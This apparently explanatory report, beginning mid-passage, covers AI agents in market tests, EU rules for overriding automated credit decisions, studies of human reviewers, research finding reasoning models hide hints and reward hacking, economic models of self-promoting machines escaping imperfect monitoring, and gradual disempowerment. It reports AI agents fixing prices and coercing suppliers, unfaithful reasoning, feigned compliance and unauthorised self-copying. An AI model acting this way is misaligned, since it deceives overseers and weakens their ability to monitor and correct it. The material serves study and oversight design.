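The arena games are the exception, because the agents had a supervisor in name only, and every message to management got the reply "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." TechRepublic compares this to companies where complaints go to an address and nobody acts on them. It recommends putting explicit limits in an agent's instructions, such as a ban on false claims to suppliers. It cites a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which a plain instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every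 model.

Andon Labs could measure how much of the misconduct came from the lack of supervision by running the same games with a manager who reads the emails and sometimes fines agents that cheat. If Opus 5 stopped fixing prices, a firm could control such an agent with fairly ordinary oversight. If it kept fixing them but hid it better, the firm would no longer have the emails that revealed the scheme.

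## European rights to overrule automated decisions, and whether people can use them

European law tries to ensure that someone can step in when software makes decisions about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives rights to the person a decision affects. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design certain AI systems so that the staff using them can overrule them. Both laws apply to credit scoring, and the EU's highest court has done most to explain the GDPR rights in cases about it.

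### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the law is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. They cannot overrule it themselves, and the bank employee who reviews a refused credit application may still refuse it.

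The rule's weak point is the word "solely". Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing is automated if it happens without human intervention, so a bank might try to escape the rule by having an employee click "confirm". Guidelines from the EU's privacy regulators reject this and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

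A harder case arises when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely consumers are to repay a loan. It uses mathematical and statistical methods, which need not involve modern AI. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

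The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. Its judgment in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) holds that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU therefore attached the legal duties to calculating the score, which had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, while the bank had formal authority.

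The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have used the right to an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA calculated it. Under the ruling, such scoring is forbidden unless one of the three exceptions applies, and people do not have to complain individually for the ban to take effect.

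The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly". Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of two banks. The first lends to 10 of them. The second lends to 300, after its staff have looked at each applicant's savings and job. The score clearly determines the decision at the first bank and probably doesn't at the second. But a court that relied on these figures could be misled, because the second bank's staff might be choosing their 300 almost at random.

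### What a refused applicant is owed

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual profile had led to her refusal.

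In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that the claimant was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It must be provided even if the system is complex.

The court suggested that a company might tell the applicant how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This works well for opaque systems, because somebody can check the answer without understanding the model. If the agency says CK would have passed had she lived at her address two years longer, an inspector can change that one entry, rerun the model and see whether she passes.

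But a true answer of this kind can still mislead. Suppose an applicant needs 60 points and has 55. Two more years at the same address would add 6 points, and a different postcode would add 8. If the company mentions only the first, its answer is true but hides that it marks people down for where they live. To detect this, the inspector would have to choose which entries to change, instead of testing only those the company mentions.

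A company that claims part of its method is a trade secret must show that part to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU found that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

These rights are strong in law, but using them took years. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the ruling came more than five years later. CK won in an Austrian court in October 2019, but the city authorities refused to enforce the decision. In February 2025, the CJEU answered the legal questions that followed. It only interpreted the law, and the national court still had to decide the dispute, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Few people would go to court over the phone contract, which would have cost €240 over two years, though one person's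 case can change the rules for everyone the agency scores.

Article 22 also protects only individuals. A company that is refused a loan has no rights under it, and neither would a firm whose bid for a public contract was rejected by a system like the one Albania plans. Much of an economy's resource allocation takes place between businesses, so Article 22 does not cover it.

### The AI Act's power to override

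Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what people must be able to do when they oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply such a system in a form that lets these people understand its limits, interpret its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to decide in any situation not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Finally, they must be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

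The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes hiring, promoting and dismissing workers, and assigning them tasks based on their behaviour or traits. It also covers public benefits, credit scores for individuals, and life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples that clarify some of the boundaries.

| High-risk | Outside these categories |
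|---|---|
| Scoring someone for a consumer loan or mortgage | Deciding how much an investor may borrow against securities |
| Recommending whether someone gets unemployment benefit | Assessing a company's claim for reimbursement of costs |
| Setting the price of a health insurance policy | Checking whether a health insurance claim is valid |

A score that an agency passes to a lender also counts as high-risk, in line with the SCHUFA ruling. But the list of high-risk uses does not include setting rents, choosing suppliers or pricing electricity. It covers AI in the electricity supply only where the AI is a safety component.

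Article 14 does not apply to any of these systems yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will cover a system already in use before that date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could install a scoring model in November 2027 and keep it outside Article 14 as long as it made no significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

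This exemption seems a mistake in a law about overriding automated decisions, because the systems a bank has used longest are often the hardest to do without.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Neither law would help much if reviewers couldn't tell a good recommendation from a bad one. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how the European Commission's research centre tested this with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The professionals chose one person from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring or lending, and earned more if they chose well.

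One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate. They also showed everyone with an AI how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, so the warning and the explanations did not make them more suspicious of the discriminatory one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and the generic AI made them discriminate against women and Italians.

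Yet the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The professionals didn't single out the AI's discriminatory advice when they overrode it.

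Only a few euros were at stake and the professionals never met the applicants, so real loan officers might take more care. They would also have more information. But the result suggests that warning reviewers about a system's bias is not enough to make them correct it.

People can also follow automated advice too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments on public decisions, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a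 human expert. In one experiment, participants were more willing to accept advice that matched a stereotype, but the civil servants did not show this pattern.

So people don't have a fixed tendency to trust machines too much or too little. The value of their review depends on whether they can tell which recommendations are wrong, and this becomes more demanding as systems improve. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. A careful reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong ones, but also 5% of the right ones. A careless reviewer reverses 20% of all decisions at random.

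| Wrong decisions by the system | Wrong after careful review | Wrong after careless review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 260 |
| 10 | 54 | 206 |

The careful reviewer improves the weaker system and makes the better one five times worse. Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, where *p* is the system's error rate. That threshold is 9 for a system that errs in 10% of cases and 99 for one that errs in 1%. Review may still be worthwhile if it catches the most harmful errors, such as a family wrongly losing its benefits.

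### When review improves decisions

Some reviewers meet this standard. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline used a conventional statistical tool that scored how much danger a child might be in. A technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with what they had heard on the call and with the family's records.

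*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found a similar pattern among American bail judges, who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

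*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

For lending, this suggests giving people the cases where they are likely to know something the model doesn't, such as that an applicant missed payments because of an illness from which she has just recovered. HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, likewise concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A clerk who sees only the score and the data behind it has little to add, even if she has the legal power to overrule the decision. The clerk's advantage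 in ambiguous cases would shrink if the bank gave the model the applicant's emails and medical letters.

### Does a human in the loop excuse a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies do harm by making it seem acceptable to use faulty systems. An agency can buy a benefits model that is often wrong, defend the purchase by saying that clerks may override the model, and then blame the clerks when a family loses its income.

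The argument applies to Article 22 more than to Article 14. Under the GDPR, a decision falls outside Article 22 once a competent reviewer is added, whether or not the reviewer catches any mistakes. Under the AI Act, oversight is meant to address risks that remain after a developer has met the other requirements, so a reviewer is not supposed to make up for a bad model. But the text of Article 14 does not require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors. It requires only that they be "enabled" to override the system, and a button and a training course might be enough to meet that requirement.

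Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why it was suitable and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could then review its case. This would have caught the problem in the Commission's experiment, because a bank that ran the same test on its own staff would have learned that they didn't resist the discriminatory AI. But an agency that fails the test goes back to unaided officials, who have prejudices too. A fair test would have to compare the system and its reviewers with people deciding alone.

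### Can reviewers trust the explanation?

Reviewers might do better if the system gave an explanation with each decision. Language models can already write fluent explanations, and "reasoning" models write out a chain of steps before they answer, but those steps may leave out what determined the answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint was information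 that the model appeared to have obtained without permission, Claude mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%.

Claude's misleading explanations were also longer on average than its honest ones, so a reviewer could not treat detail as a sign of honesty. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where picking a planted wrong answer earned a high score. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, and in most of the settings they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. Some made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

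Later work is more hopeful, at least for difficult tasks. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with clues that took work to use. A model that had to work through the clue in writing almost always revealed that it was using it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that monitors caught more misbehaviour when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning generally made misbehaviour easier to catch.

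These results are compatible, because a model can leave out a simple influence but has difficulty doing a complicated calculation without writing it down. This is more worrying than reassuring for a lender, because an applicant's postcode or foreign-sounding name is as easy to use as the professor's opinion, and could sway a model without appearing in its written reasoning. A complicated fraud would be more likely to appear there. The models in these experiments are from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

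A false explanation can be worse for a reviewer than no explanation. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but generates an explanation that her income is irregular. The reviewer checks her payslips, sees that her income does vary, and confirms the refusal. Without the explanation, the reviewer would have known that the reason was missing, and might have compared the applicant with others on similar incomes who got loans. The explanation also misleads the applicant, who will contest the point about her income and leave the real reason unchallenged.

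Experiments support part of this. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. When the AI explained its answers, people were more likely to accept them, whether right or wrong, and their final answers were no more accurate than when the AI showed only how confident it was. Accurate information about which characteristics their AI favoured also did not help the professionals in the Commission's study resist its influence.

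Reviewers should therefore treat a model's explanation as a claim to test. They can also use the CJEU's suggestion of changing the applicant's data for this purpose. If a reviewer replaces the irregular income with a steady one and the model still refuses the loan, the stated reason does not fully explain the refusal. Software could run such checks on every refusal and show the reviewer only the cases where the explanation failed.

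### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can also test its reviewers directly. The simplest method is a random audit, in which a second person decides a sample of cases without seeing the model's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Recognising a wrong refusal is harder, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending small amounts to a few refused applicants chosen at random, but it would have to accept some losses.

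Audits also give reviewers feedback on their decisions, which they usually lack. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they never found out whether decisions had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases, and clear guidelines for overriding. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader says companies should record what a system ranked, filtered out or set as the default, and who approved the result. An auditor could then see which suppliers or applicants never reached the reviewer.

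Planting errors is a more demanding test. For example, RealPage could show its managers deliberately bad rents. Airports already test their baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Laboratory experiments support the idea, showing that people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer of a very accurate credit model is also looking for something rare, because the model makes few errors. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards.

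Searching an image is simpler than judging a loan. Much of the improvement also comes from people becoming more willing to report a target, so they report more targets that are not there. A reviewer who has just learned that she missed two planted errors may start to reverse sound decisions. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, a small increase in such reversals would outweigh the benefit of the extra errors she catches. A bank that plants errors should therefore also count how many correct recommendations its reviewers overturn.

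## A market model in which opaque AI crowds out human consumption

European law relies on people to correct automated decisions one at a time, whereas markets are supposed to correct bad decisions without a reviewer, because a machine that wastes resources costs its owner money. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) use a mathematical model to study when this works. They find that if buyers have even slightly imperfect information about the AI in the machines they buy, people consume nothing in the only stable outcome, even though they own every firm and can unplug any machine.

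### Machines that copy themselves

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity and consumption goods. Firms combine hardware with electricity to produce output, and each unit of output becomes either new hardware or a consumption good. Hardware lasts for one production cycle and must then be replaced. The supply of electricity is fixed.

Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and *H* machines produce 400*H*/(*H* + 100) units of output. (This formula is only an example.)

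| Machines | Output | Used to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. Beyond that, each extra machine adds less output than replacing it uses up, because all the machines share the same electricity. An economy with 300 machines produces the most, but all of that output goes to replacing machines.

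The AI in each machine decides how to split its output. Ely and Szentes describe the AI by a single number, *h*, which is how many copies of itself a machine makes before it makes anything for people. In the best plan, each of the 100 machines gets one unit of electricity and produces 2 units of output. A machine with an *h* of 1 makes one copy and one consumption good, while a machine with an *h* of 1.5 makes 1.5 copies on average and half a consumption good.

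Every copy inherits its maker's *h*, which firms cannot change. Firms choose how much electricity a machine gets, so they can switch it off, but they cannot make it produce something else.

### What buyers can see

In an equilibrium, supply equals demand in every market and no firm could earn more by acting differently. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if a few altered machines, perhaps the result of a copying error, cannot outgrow the rest.

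If buyers can see every machine's *h*, they can pay different prices for different machines. Suppose they pay 1 for a machine with an *h* of 1 or less and nothing for any other. A unit of electricity also costs 1. A firm that runs a machine with an *h* of 1.5 gets 1.5 worthless copies and half a consumption good. It loses 0.5 and unplugs the machine, so the outcome remains efficient.

Transparency does not guarantee this, however. If buyers paid 1 for every machine, the same firm would break even, because its 1.5 copies and half a consumption good would be worth 2, which is what the machine and the electricity cost. Self-promoting machines would then spread even though everyone could recognize them. Ely and Szentes prove only that some of the efficient equilibria are stable, such as the one in which buyers pay nothing for self-promoting machines.

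If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. Machines with an *h* of 1.5 therefore multiply faster than the others, so the efficient equilibrium is unstable. The only stable equilibrium is in the bottom row of the table. With 300 machines, each gets only enough electricity to make one machine, so no variant can outgrow the others. Machines with an *h* of 0.9, which would leave something for people, would become 10% rarer every cycle.

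Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call the result "a stark failure of the first welfare theorem", which holds that competitive markets are efficient under ideal conditions. Redistribution would not help, because people already own everything and there is nothing to buy. In the older model of *Robots Are Us* (2017), by contrast, smart machines put people out of work and so reduce demand for what the machines produce, but carefully targeted redistribution can keep people from becoming poor.

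Ely and Szentes focus mainly on a case between these extremes, in which buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine's maker produced. Their main theorem is that zero consumption is still the only stable equilibrium, however accurate the readings are.

### Why small deviations escape

Suppose readings can be wrong by up to 0.1, with small errors common and errors close to 0.1 very rare. An honest machine makes exactly one copy, so any reading from 0.9 to 1.1 could come from an honest machine, and buyers pay the full price at such readings. A reading above 1.1 proves that the machine is self-promoting. Suppose buyers then destroy all its copies.

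If the probability density of the errors falls linearly to zero at 0.1, the chance of catching a machine that makes 1 + *d* copies is *d*²/0.02, for *d* up to 0.1.

| Copies made per cycle | Chance that buyers catch it | Average surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.001 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.03 | 4.5% | 0.984 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.550 |

Machines that reproduce slightly too much spread, even though those that reproduce far too much die out. Halving a machine's excess halves its reproductive advantage but cuts its risk of detection to a quarter, so the advantage always outweighs the risk when the excess is small enough. Better monitoring makes the successful deviations smaller but doesn't prevent them. For example, if monitoring errors never exceed 0.01, buyers have a 50% chance of catching a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself, but one that makes 1.0001 copies still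 spreads.

The general proof is short. Let *a* be the largest possible error, *G*(*x*) the probability that the error is at most *x*, and *g* its density. A machine with an *h* slightly above 1 leaves at least

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

surviving copies on average. At *h* = 1 this equals 1, and its slope is *G*(*a*) − *g*(*a*). Since no error exceeds *a*, *G*(*a*) is 1. Since errors become vanishingly rare near *a*, *g*(*a*) is 0. The slope is therefore 1, and some machine with an *h* above 1 must grow.

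### How long would it take?

A small advantage adds up quickly if prices never respond and buyers never detect the greedier machines. Suppose 0.1% of machines make 1.01 copies per cycle and the rest make 1.00. The greedier machines are about 13% of the total after 500 cycles and 95% after 1,000. With the 0.5% detection rate from the table, they take about twice as long to reach those shares.

The theorem does not cover the speed of the takeover, which matters a great deal in practice. With errors of up to 0.1 in the readings, the fastest-growing variant takes about 1,400 cycles to go from 0.1% of machines to half of them. With errors of up to 0.01, it takes about 138,000, so making the readings ten times more accurate slows the takeover about a hundredfold. If each cycle takes as long as building a factory, the takeover may be too slow to matter in either case. But 1,400 cycles could pass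 in a day if each takes only as long as copying software.

### Where the result is fragile

The claim that any imperfection is fatal depends on the shape of the errors. Suppose instead that every error up to 0.1 is equally likely. Buyers would then have a 5% chance of catching a machine that makes 1.01 copies, instead of 0.5%. Such machines would each leave only 0.96 surviving copies on average and die out. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that the density of errors is continuous. That is reasonable for most measurements, but it means the theorem does not cover every kind of noise.

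Buyers in the model also keep no records. A single reading has a typical error of 0.04, too large to distinguish 1.01 copies from 1.00. Averaging 400 readings from the same family of machines would reduce the error to about 0.002, small enough to detect an excess of 0.01. A family that spreads also produces more readings, which would make it easier to detect.

The final state is hard to take literally. Machines and electricity are worth nothing there, so firms earn nothing whether or not they run their machines. If running a machine cost even a little, its owner would switch it off. Ely and Szentes also test stability only against small numbers of altered machines, and do not trace how the economy would get from plenty to zero consumption. People would presumably notice shortages along the way. The model is therefore better evidence that prices alone cannot protect an efficient economy than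 that consumption would fall to zero.

Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggested other changes to the model, including dropping the assumption that doubling all inputs doubles output. Rising costs would then make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. This would slow the growth of the machine population, but self-promoting machines would keep their advantage unless their costs rose faster than those of honest machines.

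The post also suggested richer contracts, because people in the draft could only destroy the mutants they detected. Rewarding a machine would not work in this model, since incentives do not change its *h*, but a contract with the seller might. A buyer could hold back part of the price until she had measured what the machine's own copies did, which would give sellers a reason to unplug suspicious machines.

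### Does AI development work this way?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that natural selection needs differences between individuals, inheritance, and variants that spread at different rates. Ely and Szentes assume perfect inheritance. Software can be copied exactly, but AI systems do not yet build their own chips and data centres, and a new AI model is not a copy of the last one.

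Ely and Szentes use self-copying to stand for any way in which AI promotes the spread of AI, including its use in training other AI. Models increasingly help build their successors, for example by writing code and training data, and a successor may inherit tendencies from that work. But its developers also change the data and training methods, and they decide whether to release it. Suppose a firm's AI agent always recommends spending 1% too much on AI services. This is a plausible modern version of an *h* of 1.01, but the tendency would spread only if other firms copied the agent or later agents were trained on its advice.

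In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that human choice makes AI more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. Developers and customers can select for docility, so selfish traits need not win even in a ruthless market. This is a good objection to the idea that competition must favour selfish AI, but it does not fully answer Ely and Szentes. Firms in their model also choose which machines to run, but their selection fails because they cannot see small differences between machines.

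Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. These results show that copying outside human control is technically possible, but not that such copies could earn enough in a market to cover their costs.

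An experiment from October 2026 shows how a market can change AI agents in ways nobody intended. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 agents arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions. The agents never learned how the market worked or how they were doing.

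In one market, agents earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 for each token they wrote. Over ten runs, average accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less earned more but made more mistakes. Some of the surviving instructions were to work in silence. In another market, which fined agents for wrong answers and did not charge for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%.

The experiment supports Ely and Szentes's general idea that a trait can spread if buyers do not price it properly. But the researchers built the copying into the market, and any real customer could have checked the arithmetic. The danger is greater for work that customers cannot easily check, such as long-term investment advice.

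Ownership is the biggest difference between Ely and Szentes's model and today's AI industry. In their model, nobody owns a machine's design, and each firm is a single machine. Today, a few developers control most of the leading AI models and could withdraw or correct a faulty version for all their customers at once. AI models that anyone can download are closer to Ely and Szentes's machines, because their developers cannot recall them. Central ownership is also dangerous because copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes, as Hadfield and Koh point out. A developer could introduce a bias into thousands of firms with one update, without any slow process of selection.

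### Audits and limits on copying

An audit can change the model's result if it is at least as likely to catch a small deviation as a large one. Suppose inspectors pick one machine in 200 at random each cycle, compare its software with an approved version, and destroy the machine and its copies if anything differs. With reading errors of up to 0.1, the fastest-growing variant gains just under 0.5% per cycle, so these inspections would stop it. The inspectors would not need to understand the software, only to see that it had changed.

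This works for copying errors, but not for a new model that is meant to differ from the old one. Inspectors would then have to test its behaviour, and they could again mistake a slightly self-promoting model for an honest one.

A limit on copying has to apply to each machine, not just to the total. Suppose a government capped the number of machines at 100 and scrapped any surplus at random. Self-promoting machines would still displace the others within the cap. Eventually, each machine would use its 2 units of output to make two copies, half of these copies would be scrapped, and people would get nothing. If people ran the copying themselves and made one replacement for each machine, no machine could get more copies by promoting itself.

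Hadfield and Koh discuss registering AI agents, keeping records of their behaviour and licensing them for sensitive work. Records that identified which agents shared a design would let buyers pool their readings. The records would be less useful if agents could erase or falsify them, which Hadfield and Koh consider possible. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure whether an AI system can evolve before deciding whether to control its copying. This would avoid burdening ordinary software that cannot reproduce.

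*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing families of AI systems that may evade human control or only appear to comply. In this model, penalties that are too weak do not discourage selfish behaviour, but penalties that are too strong can make evasion or feigned compliance more profitable than real compliance. Ely and Szentes's model omits this problem because its machines cannot disguise their *h*.

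Lo and Zhao also find that natural selection can favour helpful AI even though helping is costly. AI systems that share software or data centres can all fail together, and people may then choose to restore the ones that helped them. This works only while people can tell which systems helped and the systems still need people to restore them. Even then, selection may favour too little help for people to survive.

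### If AI agents do the checking

In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), Chassang removes human control from the model entirely and asks whether AI agents could police one another. In the simulation, AI agents run 100 farms that grow hops or barley. They trade to make beer, then decide how much to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. Agents compete for 40 farms each round, and those that invest more tend to win more of them. Each new farm inherits the winner's written principles, and agents also revise their principles after every round.

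Chassang tried four sets of starting principles for the agents. All included instructions to avoid rotten seeds and, at least when trading with a partner that shared, to send people half the beer.

| Additional rule | Share of beer sent to people | Total beer sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 2,371 |
| Refuse to trade with farms that do not share | 22% | 3,412 |
| Also refuse farms that are not selective about their partners | 27% | 3,472 |
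| The same, but relax the rules when sharing becomes rare | 33% | 4,334 |

These figures are averages over ten runs of 100 rounds. Refusing to trade with selfish farms slowed their spread, but it also wasted hops and barley. The strictest rule raised people's share of the beer but did not significantly increase the amount they received, because about a quarter of possible trades failed. Chassang's mathematical analysis shows that strict farms also lose ground quickly once they are a minority, because they have few partners left. The flexible rule worked best because it let those farms keep trading.

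None of the rules stopped the decline. By the last 20 rounds, people were getting only about 6% of the beer under the first three rules, and their share was still falling under the fourth. To reduce the computing needed, Chassang made the farms change hands and revise their principles unusually often, so a real decline might be much slower.

The agents could also read a partner's principles before trading, which Ely and Szentes's buyers cannot do. Chassang recognises that this is a strong assumption and suggests that agents could judge one another by their actions instead. But a farm that sent people slightly less beer each year would then be hard to tell from an honest farm that had a bad harvest.

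## The argument for gradual takeover through the economy

In Ely and Szentes's model, people end up with nothing because machines copy themselves slightly too often. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of a real economy for a simpler reason, which is that it would no longer depend on them. The argument doesn't require a sudden advance in AI or an AI system that seeks power. It also covers culture and the state, but begins with work and spending.

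### Why economies serve people

People in rich countries can buy coffee almost anywhere, even though the farmers, truck drivers and baristas who supply it work mostly for their own benefit. These workers want the customer's money, and the customer has money because someone else wants her work. To show how much of the American economy consists of people producing things for other people, Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and that consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70%.

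People also steer the economy on purpose when they strike, boycott a company or refuse to work for one. But Kulveit and colleagues think the economy's dependence on workers and customers does more to keep it serving people. Nobody designed this protection, and it is easy to overlook because every economy so far has had it.

They expect AI to remove it in several steps:

1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at nearly all mental work. When earlier machines took over weaving or arithmetic, people moved to other jobs, but AI could do those too.
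2. People earn less and so have less to spend, which gives firms less reason to make what they want. AI systems also take over more of the choices about investments, suppliers and hiring.
3. Firms that keep close human oversight are slower and more expensive, and they lose business to firms that don't.
4. Companies that profit from automation use their money to influence law and public opinion, and the new laws help them automate further.

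Competition favours AI for reasons other than the quality of its work. A firm can copy a good AI system for the price of the computing power, but training a human expert takes years. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage and safety rules for human workers, while few such rules apply to software. And once students expect AI to do a job, fewer train for it, so firms that would have preferred people may not find any.

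The state also depends on people, for taxes and for the work of soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A state that got its tax revenue from AI companies and ran its offices and security forces with AI would need its citizens much less. It would then have less reason to protect them, even if they relied on it for their income.

### Richer but less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay well off, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. Most economic activity might eventually serve purposes that mean nothing to them. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

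Relative disempowerment can become absolute if people and AI systems compete for the same scarce things. Suppose people control an income of 90 that grows by 3% a year, and AI systems control an income of 10 that grows by 15%. Both groups spend the same fraction of their income on renting land, and there are only 100 plots.

| | At the start | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Income people control | 90 | 218 |
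| Income AI systems control | 10 | 662 |
| People's share of income | 90% | 25% |
| Rent per plot (start = 1) | 1 | 8.8 |
| Plots people can afford | 90 | 25 |

People have more than twice their previous income and may find most goods easier to afford, but they can rent little more than a quarter of the land they had before. They could tolerate losing golf courses but not farms. The example assumes that AI systems bid for land and that nobody limits how much they can rent.

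### What the figures cannot show

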